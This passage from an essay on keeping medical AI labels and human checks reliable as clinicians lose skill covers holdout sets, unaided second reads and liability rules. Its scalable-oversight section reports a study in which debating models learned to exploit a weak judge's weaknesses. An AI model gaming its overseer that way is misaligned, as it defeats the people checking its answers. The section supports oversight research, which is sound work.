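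Rules can also catch errors that AI judges miss. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined AI agents on tau2-bench, a test that simulates customer service. In ten episodes on which two human annotators had agreed, the agent committed to an action too early. The benchmark's scoring failed all ten, while both AI judges passed them.

Medicine has few rules of this kind. A script can calculate a patient's risk score without error, but someone or something still has to take the right values from the notes.

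### What remains for people

When a new disease appears, no archive of cases exists and no older model can recognise it. Clinicians have to notice that certain patients have something in common and provide the first labels. Experts also have to settle disputed definitions, as when investigators merged types of Martian terrain to suit a mission. Follow-up can show whether a patient became ill, but doctors still have to decide how mild a condition must be before they stop calling it a disease.

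People also decide what counts as a good result. Froomkin and colleagues point out that clinicians can change their aims as they learn, for example by giving more weight to a treatment's side effects, whereas an AI pursues the target its makers set. They write that the machine "has no natural notion of a 'mistake'" and has to learn the concept from a person.

A few good experts may be enough for much of this work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested AI judges that assess the quality of sources. A judge built with experts' guidance agreed closely with experts about which sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Two AI systems that wrote their own criteria scored 0.30 and 0.03. A company could therefore use a few experts to guide a judge that assesses many thousands of answers, though the judge would repeat their oversights.

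Judging creative work is harder to leave to AI. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), human experts and ten leading language models rated proposals from teams that had received AI help at different stages or not at all. Experts and models both rated the teams with AI above those without it. But the experts rated proposals from teams that got AI late as less original and less fitting than those from teams that got it early, while the models' ratings showed no such difference. No test comparable to a biopsy can show who was right about originality, so if experts' standards shifted towards what AI tends to produce, it would be hard to prove that anything had been lost.

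### Helping people judge what they could not produce

Developers of language models increasingly need people to judge answers that those people could not have written. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. One of its main proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

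*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side, which is similar to the usual situation of a grader, who reads one confident answer.

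The gain is encouraging, but people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before reading it, their accuracy was below 50%, probably because about half of them held a false belief about the wider topic. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy with weighted voting. Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

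Other work suggests that such methods reduce the need for skill without removing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger. Another approach is to split a hard question into easier parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts, such as deciding how much weight an experiment deserves, will still require judgement, and that experts will disagree about them.

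A judge's knowledge also affects how readily she defers to a model. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where their ratings had differed from a model's. They adopted the model's answer more often when the question was further from their specialty. This may have been reasonable, since the model's explanations clarified details they didn't know. But a specialist who has lost skill might also defer more often, even on questions she could once have answered herself.

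None of these experiments tested professionals who had lost skill. Such professionals would still know far more than Carro and colleagues' participants, so a debate might help them more, but it could also mislead them. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge made debating models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

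## How would an unassisted reference group work, and what would it cost?

To find out whether its model or its labelers have got worse, an AI maker needs a comparison that AI has not influenced. An unassisted reference group, made up of practitioners who keep working, or keep reading a sample of cases, without AI, could supply one. Three arrangements could provide such a comparison, and they are easy to confuse.

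| Arrangement | Who goes without AI | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout patients | Some patients, and their doctors while treating them | How patients fare when the model does not affect their care | Worse care for those patients, if the model works |
| Permanent unaided practitioners | A group of professionals, all the time | What people without AI habits would conclude | Salaries, training and enough practice |
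| Unaided second reads | A reader, for a random sample of cases | What the AI-assisted reading missed | Reading time and false alarms |

With second reads, every patient still gets AI-assisted care, and a radiologist who has seen neither the AI's output nor the first report reads a random sample of the same scans. A hospital could combine two of the arrangements by giving this job to permanent unaided practitioners. Second reads can't replace holdout patients for every purpose. A second reader can find a missed tumour, but can't tell the maker of a risk score what would have happened to a patient whom doctors treated because of the score, had they not given that treatment.

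### The proposals of 2019

Froomkin and colleagues consider dividing the population in two and giving AI-informed care to only one part. They call this "likely a non-starter" for anyone convinced that the AI is better, because the control group would get substandard care. They also see no good way to decide how large the control group should be or how long to keep it, since a problem that hasn't appeared after several years could still appear later. But they acknowledge that without a control group, doctors looking for an AI's errors may have nothing to compare the AI with.

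Another version would give every patient AI-informed care but divide the population among several AI systems, each learning only from its own patients. The systems would occasionally share what they had learned. Froomkin and colleagues think this is a poor solution too, because models usually become more accurate with more data, so splitting the records could make care worse for everyone.

They were more attracted to a corps of expert radiologists, paid for by a tax on medical AI. Its members might work at the National Institutes of Health or be spread among teaching hospitals. They would monitor the accuracy of AI systems, create training data when makers needed it, do research on reading scans and respond to medical emergencies. This would presumably cost less than preserving the whole profession. But it would be hard to tell from the market how many people the corps needed or what its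 budget should be, and recruiting and training good people would be difficult. The ideal member would have advanced training in both medicine and machine learning. The authors expected some conservative medical faculties to resist such a curriculum.

Monitoring alone might not take many people. Suppose the corps checked 20 AI products a year by reading 12,000 scans for each, at five minutes a scan. That is 20,000 hours of work, or about a dozen full-time radiologists. But a dozen people could not take over the country's scans if a widely used system failed, so the size of the corps would depend mostly on what emergencies it had to cover.

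No hospital or AI maker appears to run a permanent group of this kind.

### How many patients should go without?

Researchers who study risk scores have worked out the control-group idea in the most detail. They need a control group because doctors treat patients in response to the score, and a score updated on those patients will underestimate the risk. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley and colleagues suggested that makers hold out some patients in each period. These patients would get no score, and the maker would use their records to estimate the risk without the score's influence. If the held-out patients are chosen at random, comparing them with the rest also shows whether the score helps, as in a clinical trial.

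Ordinary records can also mislead people who only want to monitor a model. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return, and follow-up appointments prevent half of those returns. The records show 20 returns, so the flags appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. As an alternative, Feng and colleagues consider data from patients randomly assigned to get the appointment or not.

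A larger holdout set gives the next model more clean data, but it also leaves more people without the current model's help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this trade-off as

total harm = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of people, *n* is the number held out, *k*₁ is the expected harm to each person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the expected harm to each person whose doctor has a score trained on *n* held-out people.

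The researchers prove that there is a single best size under four conditions. The harm to a held-out person must not depend on how many others are held out. More training data must always make the score more useful, but by a smaller amount each time. Finally, a score trained on very little data must be worse than none, and one trained on enough data must be better. At the best size,

*k*₁ − *k*₂(*n*) = −*k*₂′(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

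The left side is the extra harm from holding out one more person. The right side is the harm that this person's record prevents among everyone who gets the score. The term *k*₂′(*n*) is the change in *k*₂ from one more record.

Suppose a hospital system has 100,000 patients, and 5% of them come to harm without a score. With a score trained on *n* people, the rate is 4% plus 1/*n*, so it falls to 4.1% with 1,000 people and approaches 4% with many more. The total number harmed is lowest, at about 4,062, when the holdout set has about 3,160 people. Holding out either 1,000 or 10,000 people would raise the total to 4,109, and having no score would raise it to 5,000. In this example the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a system four times as large should hold out only twice as many people, or 1.6% of its patients instead of 3.2%.

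Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to the risk score for pre-eclampsia. They imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score updated every five years, so *N* is about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. (In the text, aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but the formulas use 37%.) The best holdout set has 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), and with it they expect 8,172 cases over five years. A second method gave a best size of 13,313 and almost the same number of cases, so a maker would not need to get the size exactly right. The researchers recommend erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

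We can also use these numbers to estimate what the held-out women would lose. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two slightly different estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Depending on which is right, the 10,271 women would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if their doctors had used the score. Using the score for everyone else would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases. The researchers did not have the score's original data and estimated its accuracy from synthetic data, so these figures are only illustrative. They also count only cases of pre-eclampsia, not any harm from aspirin.

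### When doctors carry the model's habits with them

The calculation assumes that held-out patients get the care they would have had without the score. If the same doctor sees patients with and without scores, she may learn which patients the score rates as high-risk and treat similar held-out patients as high-risk too. The nurse practitioner in Toronto seems to have done this when she began to anticipate her hospital's model.

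Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem. If the doctors' new habits last, they can be counted among the gradual changes in medicine that make updates necessary anyway. That is reasonable for a maker who only wants an accurate score under current practice. But someone who wants to know whether doctors have adopted the model's mistakes would learn little from held-out patients treated by those same doctors. To solve this, the researchers suggest having some clinicians treat only held-out patients, for example by choosing whole hospitals at random.

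A holdout set also won't preserve skill unless the doctors treating its patients work without AI often enough to stay in practice. If each doctor sees only a few held-out patients a year, the model may not directly influence those patients' records, but the doctor's diagnoses may still get worse.

### Is it right to withhold the AI?

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the objection that held-out patients get substandard care. Two of the five authors also worked on the mathematics of holdout sets. Chislett and colleagues concede that the usual justification for randomised trials does not apply. A trial can assign treatments by chance because experts don't yet know which is better. That uncertainty is gone once a score has proved useful, and a useless score doesn't need updating.

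One argument for holdout sets compares them with the alternatives. A maker can leave a score alone while it becomes less accurate, update it with data from patients it has already affected, or withhold it from some patients, who form the holdout set. Each choice can harm someone, but withholding the score limits the harm to a few people, while an inaccurate score can harm anyone whose doctor relies on it.

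How the patients are chosen matters too. Choosing individuals at random produces the most representative group, but only if nobody asks for their consent, since those who agree are likely to differ from those who refuse. Choosing whole hospitals or districts means that neighbours get the same care, but care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual. Asking for volunteers respects patients' wishes but produces a biased group. The paper adds that consent does not make it acceptable to expose volunteers to serious harm.

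They contrast two models already in use. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors can look at the scores, which are updated monthly, but they consider much else, and any harm from withholding a score is likely to be small and slow to appear. The authors think a holdout set could be justified there. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, which can kill within hours. They consider withholding its alerts, even with consent, a "gross violation" of research ethics.

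Unfortunately, the models that can do the most harm when inaccurate are also likely to be the most dangerous to withhold. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same point mathematically. If leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, *k*₁ is infinite, and the model's maker has to accept a worse score for everyone.

The objection also grows stronger as AI improves. Medical Economics cites a comparison on 56 difficult cases in which Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator was correct roughly four times as often as physicians. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital that withheld only the AI. But patients could still reasonably object to being in the group without it.

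### Reading a random sample twice

Second reads avoid most of this objection because patients in the sample get the same AI-assisted care as everyone else. If the second reader finds a tumour, the hospital can still act on it. If the second reader raises a false alarm, the patient may have unnecessary tests.

Suppose 0.5% of scans contain a finding that the AI missed, and an unassisted reader catches 80% of these. In 10,000 scans there are 50 such findings, and the reader catches about 40. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 40), so it usually falls between 28 and 52. Dividing a count of 40 by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 50.

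If the AI's misses doubled, the next 10,000 reads would turn up about 80 findings, far outside the expected range. With about 5,800 reads before the change and 5,800 after it, a hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling as a statistically significant difference. For the same chance of detecting a 25% rise, it would need about 70,000 reads in each period.

The calculation relies on knowing how many of the AI's misses the reader can catch.

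| Findings the AI missed in 10,000 scans | Share the reader catches | Found by second reads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 |

As with error reports, a reader who catches fewer misses can hide a decline in the AI's performance (third row). To rule this out, the hospital would need to test the reader separately, for instance by mixing in old scans on which an AI missed a tumour that a biopsy later confirmed. With 100 such scans, it could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

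Monitoring becomes more expensive as AI improves, as the last row shows. If the AI misses only one finding in 2,000 scans, the hospital needs 100,000 second reads to find 40 misses. Froomkin and colleagues argue that human decisions are useful as training data only if they include a good number of cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. In the original example, there are 40 such cases in 10,000 scans.

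At five minutes a scan, 10,000 second reads would take about 830 hours, or half of one radiologist's working year. If the reader wrongly marked 2% of the scans, the hospital would also have to investigate about 200 false alarms along with the 40 real findings.

American laboratories that examine cervical smears already do something similar. Federal rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that screeners have read as negative. These must include smears from some patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer, and screeners shouldn't know in advance which slides will be re-examined. The rules are meant to catch errors of any kind and don't create a group of readers who work without computers, but they show that a regulator can make a whole field pay for routine second reads.

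### Would employers keep such a group voluntarily?

Froomkin and colleagues expected hospitals to let expertise decline because hospitals don't benefit from the training data it produces. Even an organisation that paid for all the harm from its own errors might let expertise decline, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

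In their mathematical model, staff and an automated checker look for errors together, and the checker is occasionally unavailable. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for. As the checker improves, human skill adds less on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. The figures below come from simulations with assumed costs and give the share of errors detected after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

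| Quality of the checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later | Extra cost of guaranteeing at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | None |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% | None |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% | About 15% |

The last column gives the cost of always keeping enough skill to detect half of the errors without the checker. With the best checker, keeping this much skill raises the organisation's costs by about 15%, but its costs are still about a third lower than with the middle checker. In this example, the organisation could pay for a reserve of skilled people and still keep much of the benefit of better automation.

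The example may understate how much skill is worth keeping. Gan and Gan consider failures that the organisation knows about. They don't include the value of skilled people as labelers for the next model. They suggest testing the checker to reveal unnoticed failures, but their cost estimates don't count the benefit of finding them.

If an organisation tries to save money by retraining people only after something goes wrong, their skill can fall too low before the training takes effect, as Gan and Gan show. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To avoid falling below a required level of 1 until then, the staff must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. A group that only just meets the requirement when the AI fails will fall below it before the training works.

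### Keeping the readers in practice

Members of a reference group could also lose skill through lack of practice if they each read too few scans. Ten thousand second reads a year would give five readers 2,000 scans each, but 50 readers only 200 each. If 1% of the scans show a tumour, each of the 50 would see about two tumours a year. A larger group would be more representative but would need extra practice on archived scans. This could work well, since Gan and Gan cite evidence that practice on simulations taught some medical skills better than traditional clinical training did.

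Other professions require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. They also take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

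Recent practice appears to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But a practice requirement is of little use unless someone checks that people meet it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often they did.

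Nobody has established how many unaided scans a radiologist needs to read each year to maintain their skill, and testing individuals may not reveal a gradual decline. Gan and Gan calculate the precision of a test with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't. It could distinguish a person who catches half of the errors from one who catches 90%, but it couldn't reliably detect the drop over one period in their example, from 50% to about 45%. To detect a gradual decline, an organiser would have to use more cases, wait longer between tests or combine the results of several readers.

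How readers divide their time may also matter. If the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy results differ because only the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, a reader who spends six months without AI would be a better reference than one who switches it off one day a week. Neither study tested this directly.

### Who would agree to work without AI?

People may not want to join an unassisted reference group. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tested how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks but judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers than before had declined to take part, as they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

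Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay was probably part of the reason, since METR had paid $150 an hour in an earlier experiment.

A reference group of volunteers could have the same problems. It would lack the people who benefit most from AI, and if its members could choose their cases, it would also lack the cases where AI is most useful. The organiser can prevent the gap in cases by assigning them at random and recording any that readers skip. Better pay would help recruit the missing people, but the group would probably still differ from the rest of the profession.

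That difference matters less if the group's job is to find tumours that AI misses, because the group should then consist of unusually good readers. But if the purpose is to show how well ordinary doctors would do without AI, using specialists at teaching hospitals would make ordinary unaided care look better than it is.

### Readers who have already worked with AI

Many of the experts available to join a reference group have used AI for years. They may repeat some of its mistakes even when they work alone, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did after practising with a biased AI. An organiser could prefer experts with little exposure to AI, but some specialties may have few.

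Readers with some exposure can still be useful if the organiser knows how much it has affected them. Suppose they catch only 40% of the findings that the AI misses, instead of 80%. Ten thousand second reads would find about 20 of the 50 missed findings, and dividing by 0.4 would still give the right total, though with more uncertainty. The organiser could estimate the 40% from old scans with known outcomes. But if the readers catch none of a certain kind of tumour, the organiser can't estimate how often the AI misses it, however many scans they read.

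The supply of experienced readers will also shrink. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that the first doctors to work with AI are less likely to lose their skills than later generations. A reference group founded now could recruit radiologists who trained before AI was common, but it would eventually have to replace them with people who learned the job with AI.

The group could train its own successors. If it had 50 members who each stayed for 25 years, it would need two new members a year. If training took five years, it would have about ten trainees at any time. They could learn on archived scans and on copies of current ones, while patients still got AI-assisted care. Trainees might not need to avoid AI completely, since the novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer with it got mostly good results.

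New members might apply different standards from the people they replace, and a change in the group's findings could then be mistaken for a change in the AI. To detect a difference in standards, new and retiring members could read the same old scans with known outcomes.

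## What other safeguards could keep labels and checks reliable?

Few hospitals or AI makers are likely to pay for a group of people who work without AI. The simplest safeguard that leaves AI in general use is to record with every label whether the labeler had seen an AI's answer.

### Recording who saw what

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the pet-care company Mars had an AI model in production to help its veterinary radiologists label new X-rays for AI training. Without a record of which labels the model helped produce, a later team can't tell them apart from labels that radiologists made alone.

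A useful record would include which AI program and version the labeler saw, whether she saw its answer before or after giving her own, and how long she had worked with such programs. The developer could also show the AI's answers to labelers on a random half of the cases and score the next model on each half separately. If the model scores 94% against labels given after seeing the AI's answers and 86% against the others, the eight-point gap is a warning that those answers may have influenced the labelers. The gap doesn't show which labels are better, since the AI may have corrected real mistakes, so a biopsy or follow-up would have to settle some of the disputed cases.

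Exposure records mainly guard against the third link in the chain, where tests fail to reveal that labels have got worse. Nobody seems to have tested whether these records lead to better models, but the logic is hard to fault, and keeping them takes little extra work because labeling software already has the data on what it displayed. The software can't detect AI use elsewhere, such as a chatbot on the labeler's phone.

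Error reports could include similar information. AHRQ suggests that hospitals consider adding AI-specific categories to their incident reports, which might leave fewer reports too vague to show whether AI was involved.

### Answering before the AI does

A maker can also withhold the AI's answer until the labeler has committed to their own. Psychologists call this design "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people. The designs were meant to make people engage with the AI's explanations, and taken together, they reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

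To test the method on experts, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed with it 71% of the time, and the second group agreed 65% of the time. The difference nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

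The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This could be a drawback for patients, because the clinic pays for good advice that the doctor ignores. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly warns that mandatory checks can make auditors more committed to a mistaken first view.

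Doctors' reluctance to change their first answer matters less for labeling if the AI's maker stores both their first answer and their final one. The first can serve as a label because the doctor gave it before seeing that AI's output on screen, while the final one guides the patient's treatment. Cases where the two answers differ, or where the doctor still disagrees with the AI, are good candidates for a more reliable test.

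The AI's answer has to be independent as well. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians used a customised GPT-4. The AI either gave its opinion first or received the physician's answers along with the case. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. Yet in a sample of cases where it had the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A developer who treats such agreement as independent confirmation is counting the physician's opinion twice. Developers can keep the two opinions independent by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

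The evidence on time is mixed. Mars's radiologists took about three minutes per X-ray on average in both groups. Everett's physicians took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the physician-first time rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules, found that showing the AI's answer alongside the scan shortened reading times, while showing it afterwards lengthened them. In the two studies that compared the methods directly, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when the radiologist read first. The review still describes simultaneous display as more practical for busy radiologists, and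 many hospitals will probably agree.

Answering before seeing the AI's output doesn't always reduce errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a small group of doctors who saw the AI's output from the start did at least as well as those who saw it later.

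Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's protects the second link, but only against automation bias. It might also slow the loss of skill, because professionals first read each case without help, but none of these studies followed anyone long enough to test this.

### Hiding test cases in the work

Companies that hire online workers for small tasks have long mixed in questions whose answers they already know. If a worker gets too many of these wrong, the company drops them or gives less weight to their other answers. The same method could test whether a radiologist still has the skill her credentials imply.

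Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people from four medical imaging teams at Google Health for *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*. Only one team monitored its labelers' performance automatically, while the others relied on spot checks. The teams put more effort into writing clear instructions and testing labelers before they started. Such preparation can prevent serious misunderstandings. One manager found that half of the labelers had understood a question differently from the rest, which made at least half of the dataset useless. But a test taken before labeling starts can't detect a later decline in a labeler's skill.

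The best evidence that cases with known answers can measure expert skill comes from British breast screening. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that Chen, James and colleagues describe in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. It provides sets of 60 difficult cases twice a year. The organisers use pathology reports of biopsies to mark where each cancer is, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, so the answers don't depend only on what another radiologist saw.

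The scores seem to reflect skill. In *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Chen reported that 59 new readers had an average sensitivity of 73% on one test set, compared with 86% for 726 more experienced readers. In *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues matched the test scores of 447 readers to three years of their real screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice had better test scores than those who found few and recalled many healthy women.

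Test sets are also much quicker than waiting for real results. *Look how far we have come* notes that only about 8 to 15 women in every 1,000 screened in rich countries have breast cancer, so an audit can take several years to rate one reader. A labeler reading 2,000 scans could see 100 known cases in a few weeks. If she didn't know which they were, she couldn't make a special effort on them, as PERFORMS readers can.

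The choice of known cases could help distinguish a labeler's lost skill from habits borrowed from the program. Suppose the maker of a detection program collects images of faint tumours that are equally hard to spot for people who have never used it. The program found half of the tumours and missed the other half. A labeler then reads all the images with the program switched off. The invented results below show what each problem would look like.

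| State of the labeler | Finds among tumours the program found | Finds among tumours the program missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill intact, no borrowed habits | 75% | 75% |
| Lost skill | 40% | 40% |
| Borrowed the program's habits | 75% | 30% |

Without the tumours that the program missed, the maker would have no sign of the borrowed habits at all.

The maker can also give more weight to better labelers. If a labeler's sensitivity is *s* and her specificity is *t*, then

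odds after "tumour" = odds before × *s* / (1 − *t*)

odds after "no tumour" = odds before × (1 − *s*) / *t*

Suppose half of the scans in a labeling project show a tumour. One reader with a sensitivity of 90% marks a scan as a tumour, while two readers with a sensitivity of 60% mark it as healthy. All three have a specificity of 95%. The majority vote is "healthy", but multiplying the readers' likelihood ratios (18 × 0.42 × 0.42) gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of a tumour, or a probability of 76%. If all three readers had a sensitivity of 90%, the same votes would put the probability of a tumour at only 17%.

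This calculation assumes that the readers' errors are independent. If the two weaker readers had learned from the same program to ignore the same kind of shadow, their votes together would provide little more evidence than one vote, and the chance of a tumour would be closer to 88%.

Some crowdsourcing projects avoid the expense of known answers by estimating each worker's accuracy from how often they agree with others. Freeman and colleagues point out that agreement may only reflect what the workers have in common. Labelers who have all used the same AI could agree because they share its mistakes. Known answers from biopsies are safer, but they exist only for cases in which someone suspected disease.

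### Practice without AI

By late 2026, hospitals had started introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes how Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Endoscopy doctors risk losing skills after AI reliance, study warns*, UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training so that doctors can practise without AI, and some medical schools are considering limits on its use early in training.

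A simpler method is to have medical students sometimes solve problems with their laptops closed, as one professor describes in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. In the same article, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests AI tools that periodically test or coach their users. A proposal in *Ophthalmology Times* calls for compulsory simulator sessions that recreate AI failures, and for unannounced breaks from AI to test whether doctors can cope without it.

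Aviation is the usual model for these proposals. Wachter notes that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. American rules also require them to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator, on top of a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings. During this practice, the instruments show pilots immediately when the aircraft drifts off course. But a radiologist who reads a real scan without AI may never learn that she missed something, so archived scans with known outcomes are probably better practice than an ordinary day of work without AI.

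The Polish colonoscopy study is another reason to doubt that AI-free days are enough. The doctors in it worked without AI on many days, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was a lapse in attention, a simulator might not help either, since people tend to concentrate when they know they are being watched. No hospital appears to have published results showing that practice without AI preserves diagnostic skill.

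Health leaders also disagree about which skills are worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade told a conference he had once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. After 15 or 20 years, he said, the technology had improved so much that they no longer needed to. His example is a good reason not to preserve every old skill. But surgeons could tell whether a keyhole operation had worked without being good at open surgery, whereas a radiologist uses much the same skill to read a scan and to check an AI's reading of it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's errors.

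### Two ways to change the law

Practice and testing do little good if doctors are afraid to act on what they see. A doctor who overrules an AI with a better record than hers risks being sued, and Froomkin and colleagues expect insurers to discourage her from overruling it. They compare two rules that might help.

The first is a narrow protection for doctors who overrule the AI. They would still have to consult it, but overruling it would be malpractice only if the decision was grossly negligent. Failing to overrule it when necessary would still count as an error. Froomkin and colleagues point out that this departs from how courts have treated pilots, who may appear negligent if they switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. They also consider keeping the AI's diagnosis out of evidence, but doubt this would work for long, because jurors would come to expect to hear the diagnosis.

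The second rule would define proper care as AI plus "meaningful" review by a human doctor. A hospital that let the AI work alone would fall below the standard, however good the AI was. A doctor who overruled the AI would have to show that the decision was reasonable, as in any other malpractice case.

They prefer the second rule for two reasons. First, it obliges a hospital to keep doctors in the process, while the narrow protection lets the hospital decide that on cost grounds. Second, a doctor liable only for gross negligence may overrule the AI too often, which harms patients when the AI's diagnosis was correct. Under the second rule she remains liable for bad overrulings, so how often she overrules the AI should be closer to what is best for patients. They add that the law may still need some adjustment so that fear of liability doesn't make doctors too timid.

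Froomkin and colleagues expect the second rule to be expensive, because hospitals would pay for the AI and also keep the doctors whose salaries it might have saved. Some patients may then be unable to afford care that AI alone could have provided. They admit that their proposal has a "whiff of the Luddite" but call it the least bad option, and they expect lawmakers to revisit it as the technology changes.

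Neither rule guarantees enough training data. Froomkin and colleagues observe that when a doctor overrules the AI, the correction helps the next model only if the doctor was right. A wrong correction might be a useful lesson for medical students, but it adds an error to the model's training data. The supply of useful corrections therefore depends on how often the AI fails and how many of its failures the reviewers catch.

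The table shows what this could mean for 10,000 scans if reviewers also wrongly overrule 1% of the AI's correct answers.

| AI's errors | Share reviewers catch | Correct overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Share of overrulings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | about 100 | 23% |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | about 100 | 13% |

If the maker of the better AI trained a successor on every case where reviewers overruled the AI, the successor would learn more than three mistakes for each real correction. The reviewers in the second row are as skilled as those in the first, but the better AI makes fewer errors for them to catch and gives more correct answers for them to wrongly reject. If reviewers lose skill, as in the third row, the ratio gets worse. The maker would need biopsies or follow-up to identify the real corrections.

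### When review becomes a formality

Legally requiring a doctor to review every AI reading doesn't help her see a tumour that she no longer recognises. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory verification can become "ceremonial".

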